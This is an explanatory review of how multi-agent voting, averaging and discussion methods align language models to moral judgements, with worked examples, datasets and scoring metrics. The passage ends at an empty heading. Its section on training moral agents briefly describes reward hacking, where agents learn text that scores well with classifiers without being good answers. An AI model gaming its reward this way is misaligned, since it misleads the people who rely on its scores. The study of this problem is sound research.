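# Multi-agent consensus and voting methods for aligning language models to moral judgements

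## What is combined when several models judge a moral question

Multi-agent consensus and voting methods put one moral question to several language models, or to several versions of one model, and combine their answers into one. Researchers build these methods to bring an AI system's moral judgements closer to people's, on questions where people weigh different values and often disagree. The answers may be yes-or-no verdicts, numbers or whole paragraphs, and the result can depend on which kind the designer chooses to combine.

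A language model is a program that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its answers become more like them. Developers often fine-tune models using human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no reward model. It adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

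Aligning a model to moral judgements means using these tools, or just careful prompting, to move it toward a moral target. The target may be the verdict most people would give, an answer a person has written or corrected, or the position of someone who puts one value above the rest. A model can move closer to one of these while moving away from another.

Here, an agent is a language model, or a fine-tuned or differently prompted copy of one, that gives its own answer to a question. A moral agent is an agent fine-tuned to answer in line with one moral value, such as care or loyalty.

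### Why ask more than one agent

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a moral question. Sixty prefer the answer that puts honesty first, and forty prefer the one that puts loyalty to a friend first. A reward model gives each answer one number, somewhat higher for honesty, and training then pushes the language model towards that answer. The gap between the numbers still reflects the 60–40 split but not the reason for it, so a public divided into two firm camps produces the same gap as a public that found the question a close call.

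Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, give a version of this argument for building several agents. They write that RLHF and related methods treat alignment as a problem with one agent and one objective, and so cannot represent disagreement between moral perspectives. This claim, which supports the alternative they propose, is probably too strong. One model can write an answer that lays out two sides, and a user can prompt one model five times from five points of view. Separate agents clearly do add a record of each answer before the answers are merged, so a researcher can see which agents disagreed and by how much.

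Asking several agents can also reduce mistakes. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Language models can show a similar effect. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three different models estimate weights and prices from photographs, and the median of the three beat 68% of the individual guesses on average. Drawing many answers from the same model with more randomness brought no significant benefit. Five moral agents fine-tuned from one base model presumably fall between these two cases, since they share most of their training and may share its errors.

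However, a photographed object has a true weight, and it is much less clear what the equivalent is for a moral question. *Consensus Decisions* (Conradt, Roper and List, 2010), an overview of how animal groups choose, separates differences of information from differences of interest. Honeybee scouts may disagree about which nest site is best, but the best site is the same for every bee, so pooling their reports reduces error. Among many hoofed animals, females with young prefer safer but poorer feeding grounds than males do, so a pooled choice is a compromise between parties who may all be well informed. Agents built to represent different values look more like the second case, because averaging the judgements of an agent that represents care and one that represents loyalty does not obviously correct either of them.

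The idea of settling a machine's moral choices by vote predates this work on language models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They proposed learning a model of each voter's preferences, combining these into one model of society, and applying a voting rule to the options a car faces when it must decide. The votes in that system are predictions of people's choices, whereas the methods below count the models' own judgements as votes.

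### Where the values come from

If each agent is to represent one value, someone has to supply the list of values. Wu and colleagues take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of why moral codes around the world resemble one another and still differ. Earlier moral psychology had leaned towards a single root: Lawrence Kohlberg held that all virtue comes down to justice. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five roots in 2004. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, explain the idea by analogy with taste, where five kinds of receptor on the tongue underlie a great variety of cuisines. Each foundation has a characteristic violation:

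- care, against harm
- fairness, against cheating
- loyalty, against betrayal
- authority, against subversion
- sanctity (also called purity), against degradation

Sanctity is probably the least familiar to a secular reader. It is the sense that some acts are degrading and therefore wrong even when they hurt nobody.

The list is convenient for training because the Moral Integrity Corpus, a large set of prompts and answers with human revisions, carries labels for moral values. Researchers are less settled on whether five is the right number. Graham and colleagues thought later research would probably change their list, and Haidt has suggested liberty as a sixth foundation. In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, used questionnaires from 25 populations to argue that fairness is really two foundations, equality (the same treatment and the same shares) and proportionality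 (rewards and punishments that match merit or guilt). They also describe an earlier test in 27 countries in which a short form of the original questionnaire did not measure the same thing in every country. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a study of 30 societies that also relied on a short form, supports the original five. Wu and colleagues chose those five as the best-established set, which is reasonable for an experiment but does not settle the dispute.

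The dispute matters in practice once agents get votes. Psychologists group care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect persons, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. If each foundation has one agent with one vote, the three binding foundations can outvote the other two whenever all three agree. This is not a neutral starting point, because support for the foundations differs by political group. Atari and colleagues report that in the United States, conservatives tend to score higher than liberals on all three binding foundations, and liberals tend to score slightly higher on care and fairness.

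Using a description of people's moral views as a target also turns it into a prescription. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative"; they map what people care about and take no position on who is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites Edmond Awad, one of the leaders of the Moral Machine experiment, as saying that its original purpose was purely to describe people's preferences, and contrasts this with the later proposal to automate decisions with the same data. A fusion method that uses either source as a target needs a further argument that a machine should answer as people do, or as a balance of five foundations would suggest.

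### Three outputs and three kinds of fusion

An agent can output a verdict, a graded score or a written answer. A verdict places an act in one of a few classes, usually acceptable or unacceptable. Verdicts are easy to count, but they omit the strength of the judgement and the grounds for it. A graded score keeps the strength, but adding scores only makes sense if the agents use the scale in the same way, and one agent's 6 may not mean the same as another's. A written answer can include reasons, conditions and options that the question did not mention, though there is no natural way to average several of them. Designers can always simplify an output, by turning scores into verdicts with a threshold or having a classifier score a text, but they cannot recover the reasons from the scores.

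Fusion is any procedure that turns several agents' outputs into one. Voting counts or ranks verdicts that the agents gave independently. Aggregation computes one score, ranking or text from the outputs, also without contact between the agents. In consensus by discussion, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the system takes a joint answer. Conradt and colleagues define an aggregation rule more broadly, as any function from the members' inputs to a group outcome, so majority voting and dictatorship both count. The narrower sense is more useful here because counting verdicts and writing a merged paragraph fail in different ways.

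Research on collective intelligence makes a related distinction between combined and consensus decisions, but researchers define it differently. Talebirad and colleagues call a decision combined when each model makes its estimate alone and someone pools the estimates afterwards, and consensus when agents interact before they reach a joint answer, so voting and aggregation yield combined decisions and discussion yields a consensus decision. They take the terms from a 2022 review by Kameda, Toyokawa and Tindale, *Information aggregation and collective intelligence beyond the wisdom of crowds*, which instead separates the two by whether the situation requires a group consensus. For Conradt and colleagues, a consensus decision is any single choice that binds the whole group, so a majority vote qualifies. The word "consensus" in a paper's title is therefore weak evidence that any agent read another's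 answer.

Pooling answers works best when the agents' errors are unrelated, because unrelated errors tend to cancel. Agents that read each other's answers lose some of this independence, but they gain the chance to correct a bad argument or pick up an option they had missed.

### One question, several answers

An invented case shows how much the procedures' results can differ. A user writes that a friend who works in the same shop took home a £12 phone charger without paying, and asks whether to report her to the manager. Five moral agents each give a verdict, a score from 0 (certainly do not report) to 10 (certainly report), and a short written answer. A score above 5 counts as "report".

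| Moral agent | Verdict | Score | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Do not report | 2 | She could lose her job over a charger. Find out whether she is in trouble. |
| Fairness | Report | 6 | The other staff pay for what they take, and so should she. |
| Loyalty | Do not report | 1 | Do not go behind a friend's back. Speak to her yourself. |
| Authority | Report | 7 | Shop rules require staff to tell the manager about theft. |
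| Sanctity | Report | 6 | Keeping a theft secret makes you part of something dishonest. |

A majority vote gives "report", by three to two. The mean score is 22 divided by 5, or 4.4, which falls below the threshold and gives "do not report". The two results differ because three agents lean mildly towards reporting and two lean strongly against it. The median score is 6, which agrees with the vote. Talebirad and colleagues explain that the mean has the smallest sum of squared distances to the scores, the median has the smallest sum of absolute distances, and the majority verdict disagrees with the fewest voters. Squaring gives distant scores more weight, so the loyalty agent's 1 affects the mean more than the median. Whether that 1 should count for more depends on whether the agent has a strong moral objection or just tends to use the ends of the scale.

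The vote is no more robust than the mean. If fairness is split into equality and proportionality, as Atari and colleagues propose, the equality agent might still vote to apply the same rule to the friend as to everyone else, while the proportionality agent votes against because dismissal is too harsh a penalty for £12. The vote is then tied at three to three.

The result also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose the original five agents rank three options: report her, ask her to return the charger, or do nothing. The fairness, authority and sanctity agents rank them in that order. The care and loyalty agents rank asking her first, doing nothing second and reporting last. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, again selects reporting, by three to two. The Borda count, which here awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives reporting 6 points, asking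 her 7 and doing nothing 2, so asking her wins even though most of the agents prefer reporting.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict between voting rules does not arise in their own system. For any set of options, the one with the highest typical utility in their model of society wins, or at least ties for first place, under plurality, Borda and the other common rules. This holds because the condensing step in their concrete algorithm represents society by a single typical utility for each option, plus independent random variation of equal size around it. Such a model cannot contain two opposed blocs, like the three and the two in the shop case, that could lead the rules to pick different winners.

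A program that merges all five written answers might produce this: theft is wrong and the rules require a report, but your friend may be struggling and you owe her loyalty, so consider both sides carefully. This includes something from every agent but doesn't tell the user what to do. *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) warns that merging whole responses from agents with incompatible commitments risks "diluted or incoherent answers", and therefore splits each response into single moral claims before fusing anything. A merger can also fail by keeping only the most smoothly written of the five answers.

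Discussion could produce yet another answer. Suppose each agent reads the other four answers and writes a new one. The fairness and authority agents accept the suggestion to speak to her first, provided the charger goes back, and the loyalty agent accepts a report if she refuses. The joint answer is then to tell her to return it tomorrow, and that you will go to the manager if she does not. None of the five first answers contained that conditional plan. But the same procedure could have ended with the care and loyalty agents switching to "report" just because the other three had said so. That outcome would look unanimous, and only the record of the first answers would show that the agents began with a three-to-two split.

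## Test data and scores for moral answers

The shop case has no official correct answer, so to compare voting, averaging and discussion on such cases, researchers need a record of how people answered similar questions and a score for how closely each output matches it. Neither is neutral, because researchers choose whose answers count as correct when they build the data set, and which departures from those answers matter when they choose the score.

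### The Moral Integrity Corpus

Wu and colleagues both train and test their moral agents on the Moral Integrity Corpus. Ziems, Yu and colleagues (*The Moral Integrity Corpus*, 2022) built it from nearly 5 million posts on AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open-ended questions. They kept a question only if it and its top answer each contained a word from a dictionary of moral terms and a strongly subjective word, which left 217,700 prompts. Three chatbots (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo) then answered every prompt. Another word filter and a classifier removed replies that were unclear, irrelevant or without moral content, and the researchers randomly selected about 38,000 of the remaining prompt–reply pairs for annotation.

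These chatbots were much weaker than today's models. When asked whether all life is of equal value, one replied that it would enjoy seeing the user's dog die in a fight with its own.

Annotators described the moral content of each reply with a rule of thumb, a short statement that contains a judgement and an action and makes sense to someone who has not seen the conversation. An example is "It is wrong to abuse your kids". Several rules can apply to one reply and contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot admits to smoking marijuana illegally because it helps with anxiety. One rule for this reply is that breaking the law is wrong, and another is that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

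Three annotators worked on each pair independently. Each wrote one rule of thumb, noted whether the reply agreed with it, estimated what share of people worldwide would accept it, rated how serious it is to break it, and marked the moral foundations behind it. Ziems and colleagues added liberty to the original five foundations, and an annotator could mark several of the six or none. Each annotator also wrote a "revised answer", which is a new answer to the prompt, not an edit of the chatbot's reply. It had to be neutral or in line with the annotator's own rule. The fusion experiments use the revised answers as reference answers.

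The reference answers are short, and some commit to very little. One annotator, asked whether it is acceptable to discipline a stranger's child, wrote, "I don't think it's okay to discipline stranger's children." In another prompt, someone says their mother has terminal cancer and wishes she could move to a state that allows assisted suicide. The reference answer is "I think she has the right to feel that way." A longer answer that discussed the mother's pain, the law and the family would probably match this sentence poorly, even if it were a good answer.

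Each prompt–reply pair has reference answers from three annotators, so 38,000 pairs become about 114,000 rows. Wu and colleagues use the fixed split of 91,000 rows for training, 11,400 for validation and 11,400 for testing. The test rows cover only about 3,800 distinct pairs. In the marijuana case, an annotator who thinks it is bad to use harmful substances and one who thinks recreational drugs are fine would presumably write opposite reference answers. A system that answers from the prompt alone gives much the same answer on both rows, so it will fail to match at least one of them, and even an ideal system would fall short of a perfect average on this test.

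Ziems and colleagues kept each prompt–reply pair in a single split. As stated, this rule would still allow the same prompt to appear in both training and test data, with replies from different chatbots. That hardly matters for their task, writing a rule of thumb about a particular reply, but it could matter more for agents that see only the prompt.

The researchers measured agreement on the labels by asking new annotators to label each rule again, out of context. They report the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings of the same item are no more alike than their ratings of different items. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 across the attributes, which they call fair to moderate. They report no agreement figure for the revised answers. In the main stage, an inspector checked only the rules of thumb by hand, because the researchers reasonably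 assumed that a worker who writes good rules usually does the rest well too. For the revised answers, a script checked spelling and grammar, required at least three different words, and rejected any answer identical to the rule. The revised answers, which later became an answer key, therefore had the lightest human check, although every worker had first passed a trial round in which an inspector read everything.

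The 186 annotators all lived in the United States. The quarter who leaned conservative wrote 22% of the annotations. A short questionnaire showed the usual political difference in how annotators weighted the moral foundations. A fusion method that scores well on this corpus has therefore come closer to the answers of a mostly liberal group of American crowdworkers. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the corpus "not to authoritatively resolve moral ambiguities" but to help people study the moral assumptions of chatbots. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, treat each revised answer as ground truth. They also train no agent for liberty, although their 11,375 test questions appear to be the whole test split, which includes rows labeled liberty.

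### Verdicts from crowds and forums

Other data sets ask for a verdict, which is simpler to score. The commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark from 2020, describes an action and asks whether it clearly should not have been done. Wu and colleagues describe the short items as one or two sentences written by crowdworkers, and the long ones as stories of several paragraphs from online forums. Several English-speaking annotators judged each item, and the majority decided the label. The word "clearly" steers the set towards cases on which most people agree. ETHICS has both an ordinary test set and a hard one, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the set is named. Wu and colleagues mention only "a held-out test set", which doesn't identify the one they used.

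The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" supplies messier cases. People describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly, and commenters reply with a code for one of five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the other side is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Most studies reduce the comments to one label, using either the comment with the most upvotes or the majority verdict, so the correct answer is set by a single popular commenter or by the majority of those who chose to comment. Scruples, an older collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes, also relies on community judgements, in this case about which person in a story deserves the most blame.

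*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full distribution of verdicts. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and treated "not the asshole" as acceptable and "you're the asshole" as unacceptable. Language models train on Reddit and might repeat a memorised verdict instead of judging the story, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each story without the forum's style. They then asked the same model three times whether the retold story came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. The strict filter may also have removed the kinds of conflict most typical of the forum.

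The Greatest Good Benchmark measures a model's moral views without treating any answers, human or model, as correct. It extends the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire, from nine statements to 90. A model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concern impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's well-being equal weight even at a cost to oneself. Others concern instrumental harm, which means accepting some harm to achieve a greater good. The model's average rating on each dimension can be compared with human respondents' answers. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark to compare single models with groups of models.

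Such a position is only informative if it stays the same when the wording changes. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so that a respondent with a settled view should get the same score. Most models' scores on instrumental harm changed a lot, and some crossed the neutral point. The models seemed to follow the reversed logic, and the researchers suggest that safety training makes them react most strongly to whichever harm the question mentions first. The researchers also found two repeated statements and a few typing errors in the benchmark. These were easy to fix, but the effect of framing is a problem for any score calculated directly from a model's ratings.

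### Accuracy and F1

The simplest score for verdicts is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's verdict matches the label. Accuracy can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, if people judge 10 out of 100 acts to be wrong, a system that calls every act acceptable has an accuracy of 90% even though it misses all 10 wrong acts.

Precision and recall expose this. Precision is the share of acts the system called wrong that people also called wrong. Recall is the share of acts people called wrong that the system also called wrong. F1 combines the two:

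$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The system that calls everything acceptable has a recall of 0, and its F1 is 0 by convention. Another system might flag 12 acts, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, its recall is 8/10 and its F1 is 0.73. Its accuracy is 94%, which looks only slightly better than the first system's 90%.

F1 also indicates how noisy the moral labels are. Ziems and colleagues compared people's labels with the original annotators' and found an F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 57.3 for care but only 30.8 for sanctity. A trained classifier scored higher than people on every foundation, with 75.3 for care and 40.8 for sanctity, presumably because it had learned the habits of this particular group of annotators. An agent that learns "sanctity" from these rows therefore learns from labels on which people agreed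 rather poorly.

### ROUGE-L by hand

Written answers rarely equal the reference word for word, so researchers score how similar the two texts are. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though other words may stand in between. If this sequence has $L$ words, the candidate answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, then

$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

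Suppose someone asks what would happen if nobody recycled, and the reference answer is "There could be a lot of pollution. Recycling helps conserve the environment", which has 12 words. Candidate A is "Pollution would be worse because recycling helps conserve the environment", which has 10. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, both texts contain "recycling helps conserve the environment". They also share "be" and "pollution", but in opposite orders, so only one of these can be part of the longest common subsequence, and $L = 6$.

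| Candidate answer | Words | $L$ | $P$ | $R$ | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Pollution would be worse because recycling helps conserve the environment | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A plus ten further words that match nothing | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Pollution would be lower because recycling helps destroy the environment | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Recycling helps conserve the environment | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
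| Landfills would fill up and rivers would get dirtier | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third candidate says the opposite of the reference but loses only one matching word as a result. It scores higher than candidate A would with ten words added, even if those words added a sensible qualification. A sentence that does not answer the question scores highest because all its words match. The last candidate scores zero, although it is a good answer.

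ROUGE-L responds to real similarity when many answers are averaged, because answers about the same thing tend to share words. But its values in this field are low. Wu and colleagues report averages between 0.08 and 0.17. A score of 0.17 means two matching words when the answer and the reference are each 12 words long.

### BERTScore and its narrow range

BERTScore was meant to give credit for different words with similar meanings, and researchers in this line of work now report it more often than ROUGE-L. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses a language model to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about money and another in a sentence about rivers. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same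 way.

Each token in the reference is then matched with the most similar token in the candidate, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision works in the other direction, from the candidate to the reference. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024), a survey of methods for generating stories, writes the formulas with $x$ for the reference and $\hat{x}$ for the candidate:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} \max_{x_i \in x} x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

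Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the reference, and $x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j$ equals the cosine because all vectors have length 1. In an example with invented similarities, the reference is "lying hurts" and the candidate is "deceit hurts people". If "lying" matches "deceit" at 0.90 and "hurts" matches "hurts" at 0.98, recall is 0.94. If the closest match for "people" is 0.80, precision is 0.89, and F is 0.92. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, since they are often better evidence of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

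The F in this formula is the "F1 BERTScore" of the fusion papers. It has the same form as the F1 for verdicts, but it measures how closely the tokens in the answers match those in the references, not how many answers are correct. At one point Wu and colleagues call a BERTScore of 0.9007 "an accuracy", which could be misread to mean that the system answered 90% of the questions correctly.

How close is hard to judge from the raw number, because almost any two English sentences score high. The cosine can in principle run from −1 to 1. With the large version of RoBERTa, the language model that the BERTScore software uses by default for English, scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the measure's creators. They recommend subtracting a baseline $b$, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and stretching what is left:

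$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

Random pairs then score about 0, and identical texts still score 1. The ranking of the systems and the correlation with human ratings do not change.

In an example on *BERTScore*'s PyPI page, rescaling changes a raw F of 0.959 to 0.759. Solving the rescaling formula for $b$ gives a baseline of about 0.831 for the default English model. In another example, from the note on rescaling, the average on a set of translations falls from 0.931 to 0.576, which implies a slightly higher baseline of 0.838. The difference between the baselines is small compared with the effect of rescaling.

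Wu and colleagues do not say which model computed their BERTScores or whether they rescaled the scores, but they very probably did not rescale them. Their averages run from 0.853 to 0.910, and rescaled values that high would mean the answers were almost identical to their references, which is implausible with a ROUGE-L below 0.2. If they used the default model, rescaling would change the range to 0.13 to 0.47. The weakest agents would then score not far above randomly paired sentences, and a gap of 0.01 between two raw scores would become about 0.06, so small differences in the published tables are not necessarily trivial.

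The PyPI page advises researchers to publish a code that records the model, layer and software version, because these settings affect the score. Even a different version of the underlying software library can change it. The page also recommends a newer model over the default because the newer model's scores agree better with human ratings.

### How far the scores follow human ratings

The evidence for BERTScore comes largely from machine translation. According to PyPI, the score correlates with human judgement, and its creators used human ratings of translations from 2016 to choose which layer of each model to take the vectors from. A reference is a fair standard for translation because a good translation must have the same meaning as the reference. But a moral question can have several good answers with different meanings, so distance from one annotator's answer may reflect a mistake, a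 different value, or just a different example.

Ziems and colleagues provide a useful check on moral text, although their systems wrote rules of thumb rather than answers. They scored each rule automatically by its best match among the three annotators' rules. Three workers also rated each of 200 rules per system from 1 to 5 for relevance to the chatbot's reply. Four of the eleven systems are enough to show the problem (the two automatic scores are multiplied by 100).

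| How the rule was produced | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random from the training data | 26.23 | 89.60 | 2.37 |
| Copied from the most similar training conversation | 33.07 | 90.98 | 3.65 |
| Written by BART (random sampling) | 40.56 | 91.52 | 2.30 |
| Written by GPT-2 (beam search) | 51.57 | 93.45 | 4.03 |

GPT-2 and BART are two older language models. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both rank GPT-2 highest, as did the human raters, who found its rules as relevant as those written by people. The scores are less reliable in the middle of the ranking, where they place BART clearly above the copied rules, even though people found BART's rules no more relevant than rules picked at random. BART had the highest fluency rating in the study (4.67 out of 5), so its rules probably resembled the references in form but missed the subject. Across all eleven systems, the correlation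 with rated relevance works out at about 0.41 for ROUGE-L and 0.52 for BERTScore. I would not rely on the exact values, because there are only eleven systems and several are the same model with different sampling settings.

The random rules score 89.60, well above the baseline of 83.1 for random sentence pairs from the web, because rules of thumb all sound alike. In a narrow kind of text, the lowest realistic score can be much higher than the published baseline.

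Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does not capture every aspect of value alignment, and call human evaluation essential for future work.

### Judges, ratings and distances

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to judge the outputs. The judge reads an answer and instructions, then returns a rating, a preference or a label. Erisken and colleagues, who collected more than 237,000 responses, gave their judge definitions and examples of behaviours such as yielding to peer pressure, and had it label the behaviours shown in agents' stated reasons. A model judge can detect that "helps destroy" reverses "helps conserve", which ROUGE-L cannot. But it has its own moral leanings, and the same study found that models' moral ratings change with the framing of a question. A model judge may have the same weakness, particularly when deciding which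 of two answers is morally better and not just what an answer says.

A rubric limits the judge's freedom by listing criteria in advance and having the judge score each one separately. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by rating the options before any model sees them. The benchmark puts models in the role of an android in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Three of the researchers rated each option +1, 0 or −1 for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. A model's score on each criterion is the average nonzero rating of the options it chose, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

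The three raters agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but some of their ratings are open to dispute. In one scene, the raters gave the android's option of shooting another android to obtain information +1 for harmlessness, because the information helps protect humans. Three colleagues who share a rubric can agree on this far more easily than the public would. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it cannot score an answer that proposes something new, such as the conditional plan in the shop case.

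For questions that divide people, Russo and colleagues drop the idea of a correct verdict and measure distance from the spread of human verdicts. They ask a model about each dilemma as many times as there are human judgements, and compute

$$\Delta = \left| p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{model}} \right|,$$

where each $p$ is the share of verdicts that call the act acceptable. Suppose 20 of 32 commenters find an act acceptable and the model says "acceptable" all 32 times. Against the majority label the model is right every time. Its distance, however, is 1 − 0.625, or 0.375, because it never gives the verdict of the other 12 people.

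Even if commenters and the model both had an underlying split of exactly 50–50, two independent samples of 32 verdicts would differ by about 0.10 on this measure on average through chance. Russo and colleagues report distances of roughly 0.30 to 0.34 for their better systems on the most divided dilemmas, so chance explains only part of the gap. A low distance also doesn't show that the model had good reasons, since a model that flipped a coin would do very well on an evenly divided dilemma. To compare reasons, the researchers use a classifier to extract the values that people and models mention, group these into 60 kinds, and compare how often each kind occurs. This needs no reference answer, but it depends on the classifier recognising the same value in a Reddit comment and in a model's more polished prose.

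## Merging written answers with a trained aggregator

A language model can be trained to merge the answers of several moral agents into one. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) built such a system at IBM Research, CMVA-GS (Contextual Moral Value Alignment Generative System), and described it in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*. Five moral agents each answer the user's question, and an aggregator model writes the reply using their answers and a description of the user's values. The models are old and weak by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the 2026 papers by Wu and colleagues start from this design.

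CMVA-GS is designed to find the answer that suits one user, whereas the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues was designed to find a verdict that a whole society could accept. Dognin and colleagues give the example of a company deciding whether to automate a factory, where efficiency conflicts with the well-being of employees. On this view, two managers who weigh these differently should get different advice.

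### One objective, different answers for different users

Suppose there are $n$ moral values, and for each value $i$ a reward function $r_i$ that scores how well an answer satisfies it. The scores form a vector $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$. Each user has a moral profile vector $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$, where $c_i$ is the degree to which that person holds value $i$. The value of an answer to this user is the weighted sum

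$$r^{\top}c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i c_i .$$

A user's ideal model is the one whose answers have the highest average $r^{\top}c$. Ordinary multi-objective training fixes one set of weights in advance, but here the weights, and therefore the ideal model, vary with the user.

The shop case shows the effect with two values, care and authority, and invented rewards. Ana's profile is (1, 0.2), so she mostly values care, and Ben's is (0.2, 1).

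| Answer | Care reward | Authority reward | Total for Ana | Total for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to her privately and leave the manager out of it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Report her to the manager | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Ask her to return it, and report her if she refuses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Ana should hear that she ought to speak to her friend, and Ben that he ought to report her. The conditional plan wins for neither of them, and no profile with non-negative weights would select it. For a user who weights the two values equally, the plan scores 1.2 and reporting scores 1.3. A weighted sum can therefore reject a balanced answer for every user, even if many people would call that answer the fairest. If the plan's rewards were 0.7 and 0.7, it would win for the user with equal weights, so small differences in the reward scores can change which answer is selected.

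Dognin and colleagues train each CMVA-GS agent on its own reward alone and train the aggregator to reproduce human-written answers, so the system does not maximise $r^{\top}c$ in practice. The formula describes their goal, and experiments are needed to show whether the system meets it.

### Five agents trained on five rewards

The rewards come from classifiers trained on Social Chemistry, a 2020 data set of people's moral judgements on described actions. Dognin and colleagues sorted the judgements into two classes, negative and neutral-or-positive, and trained a classifier for each of the five moral foundations. An answer's reward is the classifier's estimated probability that it belongs in the neutral-or-positive class. An answer can therefore earn a high loyalty reward without expressing loyalty, as long as nothing in it looks disloyal. The researchers trained the classifiers on descriptions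 of actions but used them to score a chatbot's advice.

All five agents start from the same 12-billion-parameter chatbot, which comes from the open-source OpenAssistant project. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for the reinforcement learning step in RLHF. PPO limits how much each update can change the language model. The classifier replaces a reward model trained on pairs of answers.

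Training of this kind can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce text that scores well but isn't good. The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. In *ComVas*, a 2024 demonstration of the same system, Padhi, Dognin and colleagues left out this penalty and stopped training early instead. They limited answers to between 30 and 40 tokens, and after each pass through 28,160 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, they checked by hand whether the agents' English had got worse. All five agents' English got worse after the second pass, so they kept the versions from that point, after 880 updates. The decline suggests that the classifiers' scores had begun to diverge from the quality of the answers, though checking for bad English would not catch answers that were fluent but had little content.

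Dognin and colleagues then had the agents answer about 5,000 questions from the corpus that were not used in their training. The first two columns of figures below give the average reward before and after training, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Value | Starting model | Moral agent | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% | 86% |
| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% | 49% |
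| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% | 68% |
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% | 87% |
| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% | 93% |

These figures show that PPO raised the reward, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers used the same classifiers to give the rewards and to measure the results. Testing on new questions guards against memorised answers, but an agent could still do well by learning what the loyalty classifier scores highly. To show that the agents became more loyal or more caring, the researchers would have needed human raters, or at least classifiers trained on other data.

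The table also doesn't show whether the five agents differ from one another, because Dognin and colleagues score each agent only on its own value. If the loyalty agent also gained 20 points on care, and the care agent gained as much on loyalty, then training may have made all five agents more agreeable in the same way. There would then be little point in merging their answers, which would all come from the same point of view. A table of every agent's score on every value would have shown whether this happened.

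### Training the aggregator

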